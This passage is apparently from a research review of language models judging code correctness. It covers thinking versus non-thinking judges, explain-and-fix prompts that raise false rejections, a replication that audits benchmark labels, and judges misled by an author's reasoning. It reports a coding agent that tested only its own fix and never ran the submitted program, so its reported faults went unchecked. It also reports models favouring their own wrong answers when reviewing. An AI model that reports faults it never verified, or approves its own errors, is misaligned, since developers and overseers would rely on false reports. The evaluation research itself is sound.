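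In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of thinking by switching it on and off in three small Qwen3 models while keeping the prompt the same. The task, from the RewardBench collection, was to choose the better of two replies. With thinking on, the 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy rose from 79.1% to 89.7%. Its largest gain was in the category covering mathematics and code, from 77.1% to 96.1%.

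Two other aids needed more computation than thinking and raised the average less. Seven worked examples in the prompt added 4.5 points but needed over eight times as much computation as the plain prompt, while thinking needed less than twice as much. Combining several attempts without thinking, a form of self-consistency, tripled the computation and added 0.9 points. For judgements about safety, however, a written list of criteria helped more than thinking, raising accuracy from 84.2% to 95.3%, while thinking raised it only to 87.7%.

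Training a model to reason therefore seems to work much better than asking an ordinary model to do so. This is probably because the training rewards right answers on problems with checkable solutions, so the model learns habits that lead to them, such as rechecking a step or abandoning a bad approach. An ordinary model told to think step by step may write what looks like an analysis without having learned those habits. This would fit GPT-4o's results on altered programs, where its analysis often skipped the line that mattered.

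### When reasoning helps, adds nothing or does harm

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, also compared Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters with thinking on and off, using three collections of paired answers. Thinking improved accuracy most in mathematics and coding. It helped little on questions about safety and factual knowledge, and sometimes lowered accuracy.

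Zhang and colleagues identified three patterns by reading individual cases. Reasoning helped when the judge had to check something, such as the steps of a calculation. It was redundant when the better answer was obvious. It did harm when it led the judge to consider irrelevant points, for example if a reviewer rejected a sound migration because of its variable names. These patterns plausibly explain the results, but because they come from examples, they do not predict how often each will occur.

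Drift detection combines two of these types of question. Thinking helps most with checking, such as working out what a function returns, and least with knowledge, such as remembering how Python 2 divides. A thinking reviewer should therefore do well on a long function whose rules it knows, but may gain little on a short one that depends on an obscure difference between versions.

In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) had 16 small models mark single answers as correct or incorrect, either within ten tokens or after reasoning at length. On mathematics, 8 of the 13 models that could do both were more accurate with the quick verdict. This only appears to contradict the finding about mathematics, because these judges also saw the official answer. They just had to check whether two numbers matched, which took little reasoning.

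The same distinction applies to migration. A reviewer that is given the outputs of the old and new programs, 2 and 2.5, only has to compare them. Reasoning is more useful when the reviewer has only the programs and must work out both outputs itself. A team that can run both programs therefore has much less need for a reviewer that reasons well, at least for the inputs it runs.

On general questions, 8 of the 13 models did better with reasoning. When Qwen3-4B judged answers about what a pronoun refers to, its accuracy rose from 71.4% to 94.6%. Laddha and colleagues suggest that common-sense problems are hard to settle in ten tokens. That does not fully explain the gain, because the judges had the official answers to these questions as well.

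More reasoning is not always worth the extra computation. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, deeper reasoning made judges only slightly more consistent. Having the judges write their own criteria first helped more. It cut by 16.1% the rate at which they contradicted themselves when the answers were swapped. Zhang and colleagues trained a small program to decide, for each case, whether the judge should reason. On cases similar to the program's training data, this approach was at least as accurate as reasoning every time and used about half the computation.

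### Choosing between answers and approving one

Most of the evidence for judges that reason before giving a verdict comes from tests where they choose between two answers, exactly one of which is right. A judge can succeed at this without being sure that either program works, as long as one looks worse. A migration reviewer also sees two programs, but the old one is the standard, and the reviewer must decide whether the new one matches it. The reviewer has no second attempt at the migration to compare with the first, which would make an error easier to notice.

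To measure how much the comparison helps, Jiang and colleagues had ten thinking judges score each program separately, from 1 to 5, then checked which program in each pair scored higher. The figures are percentages of the pairs in the program-writing task.

| Judge | Right program scored higher | Wrong program scored higher | Tie | Accuracy when choosing directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 46.1 | 7.3 | 46.6 | 76.9 |
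| Qwen3-14B | 45.5 | 7.6 | 46.9 | 72.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.5 | 11.4 | 49.2 | 74.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.7 | 9.7 | 51.6 | 71.2 |

About half of the pairs ended in a tie. Breaking the ties at random would give these judges 64% to 69% accuracy, less than they achieved by choosing directly. Seeing both programs side by side therefore gave them information they did not get from either one alone.

The ties matter for a reviewer that must approve or reject each program. Suppose it approves every program that scores above some cutoff. If a right program and a wrong one have the same score, the reviewer must approve both or reject both, so it makes one error whatever the cutoff is. If the wrong program scores higher, the reviewer makes at least one error. For QwQ-32B, this limits accuracy to about 73% on a set with equal numbers of right and wrong programs. A direct yes-or-no question might work better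 than a score, but a judge that picks the better program 77% of the time may not be right as often when it has to approve or reject a single program.

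## Reviewers asked to explain and repair code: a warning and its replication

Developers who ask a model to review code usually want it to explain and fix any faults, as well as judge whether the code is correct. Jin and Chen (2026) found in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* that asking for an explanation and a fix made models reject many more correct programs. The models approved or rejected one program at a time, as a migration reviewer does, but compared it with a written requirement instead of older code.

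### Five models and three prompts

Jin and Chen used Python problems from three public collections: HumanEval, Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP) and QuixBugs. They paired a correct program with a buggy one for each problem, which gave 737 pairs. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 3.1 reviewed the programs without running them, under three prompts:

- **Verdict only:** answer YES or NO on whether the program meets the requirement.
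- **Verdict and explanation:** answer YES or NO, then explain the answer briefly.
- **Verdict, explanation and fix:** answer YES or NO and, if the answer is NO, explain the problem and correct the code.

Farrag (2026) later replicated the study in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* and averaged the original results across models and collections. False rejection was 41.9% with the verdict alone, about 51% with an explanation and 60.7% with an explanation and a fix. False acceptance fell from 11.5% with the verdict alone to 7.9% with an explanation and a fix.

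GPT-4o changed the most. On HumanEval, it rejected 43 of the 164 correct programs with the shortest prompt and 120 with the longest, while its false acceptances fell from four to none. Asking Mistral Small for an explanation lowered its false rejection rate on all three collections, but asking for a fix as well raised the rate above its starting level.

Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 explanations that the models gave for rejecting correct code. In nearly half (48%), the models claimed a general error in the logic, often without giving an input that would show it. In another 14% they relied on a requirement that nobody had stated, in 13% they claimed an error at a boundary such as the last item in a list, and in 12% they misread the requirement. They rarely complained about style or speed.

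GPT-4o's explanation contradicted its verdict 61 times, nearly always because it rejected a program and then described it as correct. Gemini 2.0 Flash's did so 147 times, mostly because it approved a program and then described faults in it, much as M1 did in one of its reviews of migrated code.

### The verdict still came first

All three prompts ask for the verdict first, so the explanation and the fix come too late to influence it. The models may have reacted to the request itself, since the longest prompt adds two tasks that apply only if the program is faulty, which may suggest that a fault is likely. Jin and Chen present their result as a challenge to the belief that explanatory steps improve accuracy, but they did not test reviews in which the model reasons before giving its verdict.

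An earlier experiment by Jin and Chen (2025), reported in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, came closer. It tested two prompts that asked for analysis before the decision and did not ask for a fix. In one, the model listed each item in the requirement and checked the code against it. In the other, it described what the program should do, then what it did, and compared the two. Across three models and three collections, these prompts raised the approval rate for correct code in 14 of 18 comparisons with the verdict-only prompt. But the experiment included no buggy programs, so a model that approved everything would have scored perfectly.

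*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) directly tested the order of explanation and verdict on Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Putting the explanation before the verdict raised the accuracy of three models by about 8 points on average, and also telling them to trace the logic step by step brought the gain to 13 points. The tracing instruction did not help when the verdict came first. Two of the models also accepted more faulty code. GPT-4.1's false rejection rate fell from 58.8% to 19.3%, but its false acceptance rate rose from 1.8% to 8.8%, and GPT-4.1 mini's false acceptance rate rose from 2.6% to 14.0%. For a team worried about silent drift, the extra false acceptances could outweigh the gain in accuracy.

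### Tests that never ran

Farrag's replication began with an audit of the programs, because a reviewer should not be penalized for rejecting a faulty program that the benchmark mislabels as correct.

The MBPP tests did not check whether a program's results were correct. Each test file defined a function containing three assertions, which raise an error if a result is wrong, but nothing called the function, so the assertions never ran. Any program that loaded therefore passed, including all 533 copies of the correct programs and 252 buggy ones. When Farrag ran the assertions, 507 of the correct copies passed and none of the buggy ones did.

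The 533 MBPP pairs cover only 91 different requirements, so each supposedly correct program appears about six times on average. Eight of these programs failed stronger tests, and they accounted for 46 of the pairs. A model that rightly rejected one of the eight could therefore be marked as making several false rejections.

Of the 528 distinct buggy MBPP programs, 277 did not compile, mostly because of bad indentation, which Jin and Chen's prompt told reviewers to ignore. With indentation ignored, 28 of these programs matched a correct program with no known defect. A model that approved one of them was following the prompt, but its approval was counted as a false acceptance.

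Farrag removed programs that did not compile, that the tests could not assess, or whose labels the tests did not support. The audited set, which also included added Java versions of the HumanEval programs, had 424 correct and 612 buggy programs.

Even these labels contained errors. Farrag looked for inputs on which the supposedly correct programs failed, checked the results against the written requirements, and found 79 defective programs that had passed the audit. One MBPP problem asks for the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For an input of 7, the program labeled correct returns 6, but 6! = 720 is not divisible by 7. Farrag used these findings to produce a second, adjudicated set of labels.

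### What the newer models did

The six reviewers were Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and the Flash versions of DeepSeek V4.1, GLM 5.3, MiMo V2.6 and Qwen 3.8. The table compares their error rates, in percent, with those in the original study.

| Models and labels | False rejection, verdict only | False rejection, explain and fix | False acceptance, verdict only | False acceptance, explain and fix |
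|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original five models, original labels | 41.9 | 60.7 | 11.5 | 7.9 |
| Six newer models, original labels | 14.9 | 20.3 | 6.8 | 5.6 |
| Six newer models, audited labels | 10.6 | 16.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Six newer models, adjudicated labels | 3.7 | 5.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The original finding held, but the effect was smaller. On the audited programs, all six models rejected more correct code when they had to explain and fix it, by an average of 5.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 6.7). Farrag had decided in advance that a five-point increase would justify changing prompts, and this result is too close to that threshold to settle whether the prompts should change. The relative effect was similar in both studies. The longest prompt produced about 1.4 to 1.6 times as many false rejections as the shortest, whichever labels Farrag used.

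On the same programs with the same labels, the newer models falsely rejected about a third as many as the original five, so bad labels do not explain most of the difference between the studies. Farrag changed the models, the sampling settings, the system prompt and the means of access at once, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

In the replication, the increase from the longer prompt shrank from 5.4 points to 2.2 when Farrag corrected the labels through adjudication, so more than half of the apparent harm disappeared. Some of the extra rejections were right, and the request for an explanation and a fix may have led the models to look harder for faults.

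The adjudicated rates probably understate false rejection a little. Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs that at least one model had rejected, so some programs that every model approved may have undiscovered defects and still be counted as correct approvals. The rates also depend on what counts as a defect. Twenty-nine programs failed only at a numeric limit, for example when a number became too large for Java to store. Counting them as correct raises false rejection with the longer prompt from 5.0% to 8.7%.

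Stronger models were less affected. With the longest prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 falsely rejected 3.8% of programs on the audited labels, compared with 18.6% for Claude Haiku 5.5. The longest prompt raised Opus's rate by 1.9 points and Haiku's by 7.8.

### Reasoning by default

The newer models may have reasoned before every verdict, even when the prompt asked only for a verdict. Farrag kept the default reasoning settings for five of the models and ran Claude Haiku 5.5 at high effort. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide to running that model with the vLLM software, states that thinking is on by default. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Luna among the models that reason internally before they respond. But Farrag reached the models through other services, whose defaults may differ.

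If thinking was on, both kinds of review in the replication reasoned before giving a verdict. That may partly explain the low error rates, which then don't show how well these models would do without reasoning first. Thinking may not matter equally for every model, though. In Mahmud's tests, Claude Haiku 5.5 was right 97.4% of the time with or without it.

### Examples, and an agent that could run code

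Farrag also tested two ways of using tools. In the first, reviewers saw the program's actual and expected results for each example in the requirement, and whether they matched. This lowered false rejection with the longest prompt by 1.5 percentage points and false acceptance by 0.5. With the adjudicated labels, false rejection fell by only 0.4 points, which could be chance.

The effect is small, probably because the printed examples cover few inputs. If no example includes a negative number or a repeated value, the examples cannot settle a reviewer's doubt about one. The same problem would arise in a migration if the only examples were divisions that come out even, such as 4/2. Reviewers may also distrust the results they are given.

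In the second test, OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent using GPT-6.2 Astra, was allowed to run Python itself. It reviewed 300 HumanEval programs from the audited set with the explain-and-fix prompt. It caught all 157 buggy programs but also rejected 26 of the 143 correct ones (18.2%). The six reviewers without tools rejected 8.8% of these correct programs on average. Tools may not explain the difference, since GPT-6 Luna, also from OpenAI, rejected 16.8% without them.

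According to the session logs, the agent ran commands in 171 of the 300 sessions. In 168 of those, it replaced the submitted program with its own fix and ran only the fix. In two others, every attempt to run a program failed. It ran the program as submitted in only one session.

The agent therefore almost never checked whether the fault it reported was real. For example, if it changed the migrated line `n / 2` to `n // 2` and saw the new version return 2 for an input of 5, that test would not show what the submitted line returns. The agent may have skipped this check because its prompt included an instruction to fix the code but none to test the original.

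The agent ran commands only in sessions that ended in a rejection. It accepted 117 programs without running anything, and on this test none of them was buggy. In a migration, however, a tool cannot reveal drift the agent has not noticed if the agent uses it only after suspecting a fault.

### Testing the fix against the original

Jin and Chen proposed a filter that uses the model's own fix to check its rejection. The filter acts only when the model answers NO and supplies new code. It runs the submitted program and the fix on the benchmark's tests and on extra inputs that another model generates from the requirement, then applies these rules:

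| Submitted program | Proposed fix | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs | Approve the program, because the fix changed nothing |
| Passes | Fails | Approve the program, because the fix broke it |
| Fails | Passes | Keep the rejection |
| Fails | Fails | Ask the model again, up to twice, and keep the rejection if this settles nothing |

In the original study, the filter cut average false rejection from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. False acceptance rose slightly in most cases.

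The rule about broken fixes is risky because a model can spot a real fault and then fail to repair it. If the tests also miss the fault, the filter approves a program that the model had rightly rejected. In Farrag's replication, this kind of check turned 11 correct rejections into approvals with working tests, and 19 with the original tests, whose MBPP assertions never ran.

The filter also helped less in the replication. According to the audited labels, the six models falsely rejected Python programs 195 times, and the filter reversed 62 of those decisions. The false rejection rate fell from 12.5% to 8.6%, while the false acceptance rate rose from 0.8% to 1.2%.

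Many of the rejections that the filter kept were justified. In 82 cases, the supposedly correct program and the fix returned different results for some input. The requirement allowed that input in 64 of these cases. It supported the fix's answer in 57 and the program's answer in only two. The filter reversed 30 of the 58 rejections of programs that Farrag had not found defective.

A reviewer of new code does not normally have the benchmark's hidden tests. Farrag therefore tried the filter with only the examples printed in the requirement, and the false rejection rate was again 8.6%. Much of the filter's information comes from comparing the two programs, which does not require hidden tests.

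The filter is of limited use against drift, because it can overturn a rejection but not an approval. If a reviewer accepts the migrated division, there is no fix to test. A team that can still run the old code can more simply compare the old and new programs directly. If the old code no longer runs, a proposed fix could still help find an input on which it and the migrated code give different results. Someone would then have to establish which result the old program gave.

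### The outcome for 100 programs

Suppose a team submits 100 programs, 10 of them buggy. At the adjudicated rates, a verdict-only review would reject 3.3 of the 90 correct programs (90 × 3.7%) and 9.9 of the buggy ones (10 × 99.0%). The table repeats the calculation for both prompts and for the other rates.

| Error rates from | Prompt | Correct programs rejected | Buggy programs rejected | Share of rejections that are false alarms |
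|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | Verdict only | 37.7 | 8.9 | 81% |
| Original study | Explain and fix | 54.6 | 9.2 | 86% |
| Replication, audited labels | Verdict only | 9.5 | 9.9 | 49% |
| Replication, audited labels | Explain and fix | 14.4 | 9.9 | 59% |
| Replication, adjudicated labels | Verdict only | 3.3 | 9.9 | 25% |
| Replication, adjudicated labels | Explain and fix | 5.3 | 9.9 | 35% |

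With the adjudicated rates, asking for an explanation and a fix adds two false alarms per 100 programs and catches essentially no more bugs, but it also gives the developer explanations and repairs. When the models correctly rejected a buggy program, their fixes passed its tests 93.1% of the time, which would give about 9.2 working repairs per 100 programs. On the two strongest sets of tests, the rate was 85.1%. Other models judged that 99.5% of the explanations identified the planted error, but no person checked those judgments.

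The fixes are less reliable when the original program is correct. After Farrag excluded programs with known defects, 28.9% of the edits to correct programs failed the tests or did not run. If the team applied every fix automatically, it would repair about nine programs and break one or two (5.3 × 28.9% ≈ 1.5). That is a clear improvement overall, but in a migration the broken programs would be new drift from the review. A team that uses only the verdicts would do better with the shorter prompt.

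### Planted bugs and silent drift

The six models approved about 1% of the buggy programs, while the models in the migration study approved 31.7% of their own drifted code. If one function in ten had drifted, a false acceptance rate of 1% would leave about one error in 900 approved functions. The 31.7% rate that Reddy and colleagues found would leave at least one in 30. The studies differ in several ways that make it unsafe to apply the lower figure to migrations.

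One difference is that most of the bugs in the replication were planted. Mahmud compared planted bugs with natural ones, which language models had introduced while writing the code, using the same 42 chip designs for both. Twelve reviewers missed 28 of 504 natural bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%). Mahmud suggests that a planted bug often changes a single visible symbol, while code containing a model's own mistake looks right throughout. If natural bugs were also three times as likely to be missed in Farrag's programs, the false acceptance rate would be about 3%. That is still far below 31.7%, so planted bugs probably explain only a small part of the gap.

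The age of the models may explain more, since most of those in the migration study were much older. But age cannot explain everything, because Gemini 2.0 Flash was tested in both the migration study and Jin and Chen's experiment. If Reddy and colleagues assigned their labels alphabetically, it is probably M4, which approved 82% of its own drifted code. In Jin and Chen's experiment, Gemini 2.0 Flash approved at most 22.5% of the buggy programs in any collection. If the identification is right, the same model was much worse at noticing drift than ordinary bugs.

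Such a difference could arise because the tasks require different knowledge. A written requirement states what the program should do, for example that it should return an average rounded down. In a migration, the reviewer can infer that rule from the line `n / 2` only by knowing how Python 2 divides. A planted bug also usually leaves a visible error in the code, while a line whose behavior changed in the migration can be identical to the original and valid Python 3.

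In Farrag's study, the closest evidence on drift comes from bugs that nobody planted. A check of rejected programs found 39 more defective programs that had been labelled correct. Of these, 28 were Java translations, many with faults that arise from differences between languages. For example, −7 % 3, the remainder when −7 is divided by 3, is 2 in Python but −1 in Java. A translator who keeps the same operator can change the result, as can happen with division between Python 2 and Python 3.

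In 29 of the 39 cases, a model that rejected the program had correctly identified the defect. Current models can therefore notice this kind of change at least sometimes, even when the benchmark's tests have missed it. The study does not show how often they fail to notice, because Farrag looked mainly at programs that some model had rejected. At least one defective Java program was approved by all six models under the explain-and-fix prompt. To measure false acceptance for such faults, researchers could run every Java translation against its Python original on a wide range of inputs, including those translations that every model approved.

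## Reviewers who see the author's reasoning, and reviewers who plan their own questions

"Chain-of-thought review" can also mean two other designs. In one, the reviewer reads the reasoning that the author wrote while producing the output, and in the other it plans its own checking questions and answers them before it decides. Suppose the model that migrated the 5/2 code noted that "Python 3 divides whole numbers as before, so this line can stay". A reviewer that reads the note learns why the line stayed, but also picks up a false premise. It has a chance to avoid that premise if it instead asks what 5/2 returns in Python 3.

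### Showing the reviewer the author's reasoning

In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had four models answer questions. Up to ten models, including some or all of those four, then judged the answers with and without seeing the answering model's chain of reasoning. The judges replied "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, without first writing out any reasoning. The pass rate is the share of answers marked "certain", and agreement with the truth is the share of verdicts that were right.

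The small model Qwen3-8B judged answers by Qwen3-32B to Natural Questions, a collection of short factual questions. Access to Qwen3-32B's reasoning raised the share of answers the judge approved from 63.8% to 93.6% and lowered the share it judged correctly from 54.6% to 41.2%. A judge that approved everything would have been correct 35.6% of the time, because that is the share of answers that were right. The published figures imply that the judge went from approving 57% of the wrong answers to approving 91%, and from rejecting 24% of the right answers to rejecting 1%.

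The table gives false acceptance rates on Natural Questions, calculated in the same way. Each cell shows the rate without the author's reasoning, then an arrow, then the rate with it.

| Judge | Answers by Qwen3-8B | Answers by Qwen3-32B | Answers by DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 57% → 91% | 23% → 91% |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 32% → 38% | 17% → 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 48% → 39% | 18% → 94% |
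| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 2% → 2% | 12% → 63% |

The stronger judges could sometimes use a weak author's reasoning to detect its wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught many more of Qwen3-8B's wrong answers after reading its reasoning, although its false rejection rate also rose from 9% to 44%. It accepted only 2% of Qwen3-32B's wrong answers, but this is less impressive because it also rejected more than 70% of that model's correct answers.

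DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning misled every judge, including DeepSeek-V3.1 itself. Tu and colleagues suggest that its reasoning looks plausible even when it leads to a wrong answer. If so, the author's reasoning may mislead reviewers most when the author is a strong model, the kind a team would choose for a migration.

The effect is easy to miss when most answers are right. When Qwen3-8B judged its own answers to grade-school mathematics problems, seeing the author's reasoning raised agreement from 75.2% to 94.6%, because the model approved nearly everything and 94.0% of the answers were correct. On a harder set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, agreement fell from 67.9% to 57.9%.

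The researchers also inserted sentences into Qwen3-8B's reasoning to see what affected the judges' decisions. Four true but irrelevant statements at the start, such as the boiling point of water, cut GPT-4o's pass rate from 48.6% to 18.4% and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 24.4% to 1.0%. About 45% of the answers were right, so DeepSeek-V3.1 was rejecting almost every correct answer. Making one of the four statements false lowered GPT-4o's rate further, to 13.4%, but additional false statements had no consistent effect. The same true statements lowered pass rates less at the end of the reasoning, where GPT-4o still passed 39.2% of answers. None of the inserted errors concerned the question, so this part of the study does not show how well judges find a faulty step in an argument.

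Hiding the reasoning may matter more than opening a new session. Qwen3-14B approved 71.5% of its own answers when it judged them immediately after writing them, and 70.9% when a separate request included its reasoning. When the separate request left the reasoning out, it approved 60.2%. But Qwen3-32B's approval rate differed little across the three conditions.

These judges had to rely on memory, while a migration reviewer can check the author's notes against the old program. The reviewer could therefore catch a false claim more easily, especially if it is a thinking model. But it can compare the old and new programs without the notes, so there is little reason to risk showing them to it.

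### Chain-of-verification

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, proposed a method in which the model plans its own checks. It has four steps:

1. The model drafts an answer. Asked for politicians born in New York City, it lists Hillary Clinton among others.
2. It reads the draft and plans questions that would test it, such as where Hillary Clinton was born.
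3. It answers each question. The answer to this one is Chicago.
4. It compares these answers with the draft and writes a corrected version, without Clinton.

The same model does every step, so the method adds no outside knowledge. It relies on the model answering a narrow question about a fact more accurately than it states the same fact in a long answer.

In the simplest version, one request covers steps 2 and 3 and includes the draft, so the model may copy the draft's mistake into its answer. Dhuliawala and colleagues therefore also tried answering the questions in one separate request without the draft, and giving each question its own request. With Llama 65B, the share of correct names in lists like the one above was 17% with no checking, 29% with the draft included, 36% with one separate request and 32% with a request per question. Much of the gain came from deleting names. One separate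 request cut wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68 per list, but it also cut correct names from 0.59 to 0.38.

For the division example, a reviewer could ask what 5/2 returns in Python 2 and, in a separate request, what it returns in Python 3. Answers of 2 and 2.5 would make the difference clear. This might help a model like M1 in the migration study, which contradicted itself about division from one review to the next. It would not help a model that always gives the wrong rule or never asks about division.

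Samanta and colleagues adapted the method for review and compared it with ordinary self-review, in which the model checks its reasoning while seeing the whole solution. The adapted reviewer plans up to five questions, answers each in a separate request that includes the problem but not the solution, and then judges the solution against those answers. A reviewer's recall here is the share of wrong answers it flags (1 − false acceptance rate), and its specificity is the share of correct answers it accepts (1 − false rejection rate).

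On the first check of each answer, chain-of-verification raised recall from 55% to 59%, and specificity stayed at 89%. If 100 of 1,000 migrated functions had drifted, the reviewer would catch 59 of them instead of 55, with 99 false alarms either way.

The averages combine very different results for the eight models.

| Model | Recall, ordinary | Recall, own questions | Specificity, ordinary | Specificity, own questions |
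|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 77% | 54% | 43% | 76% |
| Llama 8B | 59% | 76% | 77% | 68% |
| Llama 70B | 42% | 43% | 91% | 93% |
| Qwen 7B | 15% | 35% | 95% | 90% |
| Qwen 14B | 21% | 52% | 97% | 90% |
| Qwen 32B | 43% | 46% | 95% | 92% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 85% | 79% | 89% | 91% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 88% | 85% | 92% | 96% |

The method helped most with models whose ordinary self-review approved almost everything, such as the two smaller Qwen models. The best reviewers, the two GPT-OSS models, missed slightly more errors with it. A team with a capable reviewer therefore has little reason to expect this method to reduce false acceptances, at least on the mathematics, science and common-sense questions in the test.

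### Why reviewers miss omissions

A reviewer who plans questions from the new version of a text can miss conditions that the rewrite dropped. Suppose a lease says that a tenant may keep a dog if the landlord agrees in writing, and a simplified version says only that the tenant may keep a dog. Everything in the new sentence comes from the old one, and nothing in it prompts a question about the landlord. The same can happen with code. If an old program gives members a discount on large orders, and the new one checks only the size of the order, the new program still runs and returns plausible prices.

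Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, found that such gaps were the hardest of three flaws to notice in a chain of reasoning. They took written moral judgements about pictured situations and removed an important step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. Each of 800 participants read one chain and said whether it contained an error. Participants flagged 39.4% of the chains with an omission, 69.0% of those with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail. They also flagged 15.5% of the sound chains, so they probably flagged some of the omissions by chance.

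Six models showed the same pattern. They detected 30% to 68% of omissions, 70% to 94% of contradictions and 50% to 88% of invented details. In another test with five attempts per chain, the models caught 42% of the omissions at least once, so repeating the review would still have left more than half undetected.

Park and colleagues explain that readers can point to a contradiction or an invention in the text, but not to an omission. Some participants may also have thought the missing step too obvious to state.

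The wording of the request made a large difference. When asked a general question about errors, reviewers caught 31% of omissions. When the prompt described the three kinds of error, they caught 79%, with the same 20% false-alarm rate on sound chains. When the prompt asked specifically about omissions, they caught 90% but falsely flagged half of the sound chains.

A reviewer of a rewrite has an advantage over these readers because it can see the original. Even so, *AbsenceBench* (2025) reports that models do poorly at noticing text removed from a document. They did better when a placeholder marked each gap, but a reviewer cannot add placeholders without knowing what is missing.

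Medical notes are a closer parallel to a rewrite that drops a condition. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave model judges the transcript of a consultation and a note based on it. They tested eight ways of judging and measured how often a judge scored a flawed note below an otherwise identical sound one, where guessing would give 50%. The judges did so 79% to 94% of the time when the note contained added or altered information, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it left something out. Voting and changes of wording did not produce a usable detector.

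Reviewers did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. With listing and checking as separate steps, they caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of the sound ones. With both steps in a single request, they caught 36.9% and raised false alarms on 6.2%. Both methods still missed most omissions, and they failed when the note repeated the missing fact elsewhere.

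Fox and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors. This differs from what Park and colleagues found for ordinary readers, perhaps because physicians know what a note should contain.

For a migration, these results suggest planning the review questions from the old program. The reviewer would list every condition, default value and special case in the old code, then look for each in the new code. This should help the reviewer catch a missing membership check. It would not reveal the change in 5/2, because the line is still there and only its meaning has changed.

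### Answering independently before reviewing

A reviewer can also avoid the author's influence by solving the problem itself before it sees the proposed answer. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, tested this with six small open models that answered questions about medical images and then reviewed their own answers. In ordinary self-review, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. Although they were not told who had written an answer, their odds of accepting a wrong one were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when it was their own than when it was another model's.

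Hiding the first answer did little to remove these errors. When the models answered again without seeing it, they made the same or a compatible error in 79.0% of the cases where they had been wrong, and reached the correct answer in only about 8%.

The researchers compared several ways of using an independent judgement. The table averages their results over the six models and five sets of questions. False rejection and Youden's J are calculated from the published figures. The table's average for ordinary self-review is slightly higher than the 71.0% reported overall.

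| Method | False acceptance | False rejection | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review with the answer in view | 73% | 16% | 0.11 |
| Answer again, then compare | 90% | 5% | 0.05 |
| Describe the image, then review the answer | 59% | 26% | 0.16 |
| Targeted check | 40% | 38% | 0.22 |

When the reviewer answered the question again, the review got worse because a repeated mistake counts as confirmation. Having the reviewer describe the relevant findings before seeing the answer helped somewhat, but the reviewer also rejected more correct answers.

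The targeted check begins with a second, independent answer but does not count it as a vote. The model turns the difference between the two answers into a neutral question about the image. In a new request, it answers that question without seeing either answer, and in another it decides which answer the observation supports. This method gave the best balance of errors, but its J of 0.22 is still poor, and it more than doubled false rejection compared with ordinary review.

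In a migration, the reviewer can answer again by migrating the old function itself and comparing the two versions. If both keep the line `n / 2`, the comparison misses the drift. This is a real risk, since most models in the migration study failed on the same numeric snippets. If the reviewer instead writes `n // 2`, the disagreement can lead it to ask what each line returns for n = 5 in Python 3 and compare both results with what the old program returned.

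The problem may be less severe for code than in the medical results, because a small model that misreads an image is likely to misread it again, whereas a program's text is unambiguous. But in Jiang and colleagues' tests, writing a solution first did not make ordinary models good judges of code either.

In a smaller experiment by Jin and colleagues, models often failed to reach the right verdict even when the prompt contained all the information they needed. Five models judged claims about whether a marked region lay in the left or right half of an image, or in the upper or lower half. They gave a correct verdict in 48.3% of attempts with no extra information, 57.3% when given the coordinate that settled the question, and 44.3% when given an accurate but irrelevant coordinate.

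## Trading programs that run but do the wrong thing: reading code against executing it

A reviewer that plans its questions well still has only the program's text as evidence. Running the program adds a record of what it does. *MintEval* (Wang, Wang and He, 2026) compared the two kinds of evidence on trading software, where a small mistake can lose money without causing a crash.

They asked models to turn plain-language descriptions of trading strategies into programs. A program that trades differently from its description has drifted, just as a faulty migration has. Since nobody can run an English description, Wang and colleagues started from programs:

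1. They assembled 800 reference programs from 20 building blocks, such as signals to buy and rules that limit losses.
2. A language model described each program in about 100 words of traders' slang. Software checked that every number appeared in the description, and another model tried to identify the building blocks from it.
3. The model under test received the description and a guide to the trading software, and wrote its own program.
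4. The researchers ran both programs on the same two years of Bitcoin prices, divided into 15-minute periods called bars. After each bar, each program chose a position between −1 and 1, where 0 means holding nothing.

The main score counts how often the two programs choose the same position:

ActionMatch = active bars on which both programs choose the same position / all active bars

A bar is active if either program holds a position or signals to open one. Suppose the reference holds a position during 200 of 1,000 bars and the new program never trades. The two agree on 80% of all bars but on none of the active ones, so the ActionMatch is 0. The score does not include profit, because a mistake can make money by luck.

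A silent failure is a program that runs without errors but has an ActionMatch below 0.9.

### Failures without a crash

The table shows the results for the 200 tasks that Wang and colleagues gave to all their models. The ActionMatch column covers only the programs that ran.

| Model | Ran without errors | Average ActionMatch | Identical on every bar | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 0.889 | 57.5% | 27.5% |
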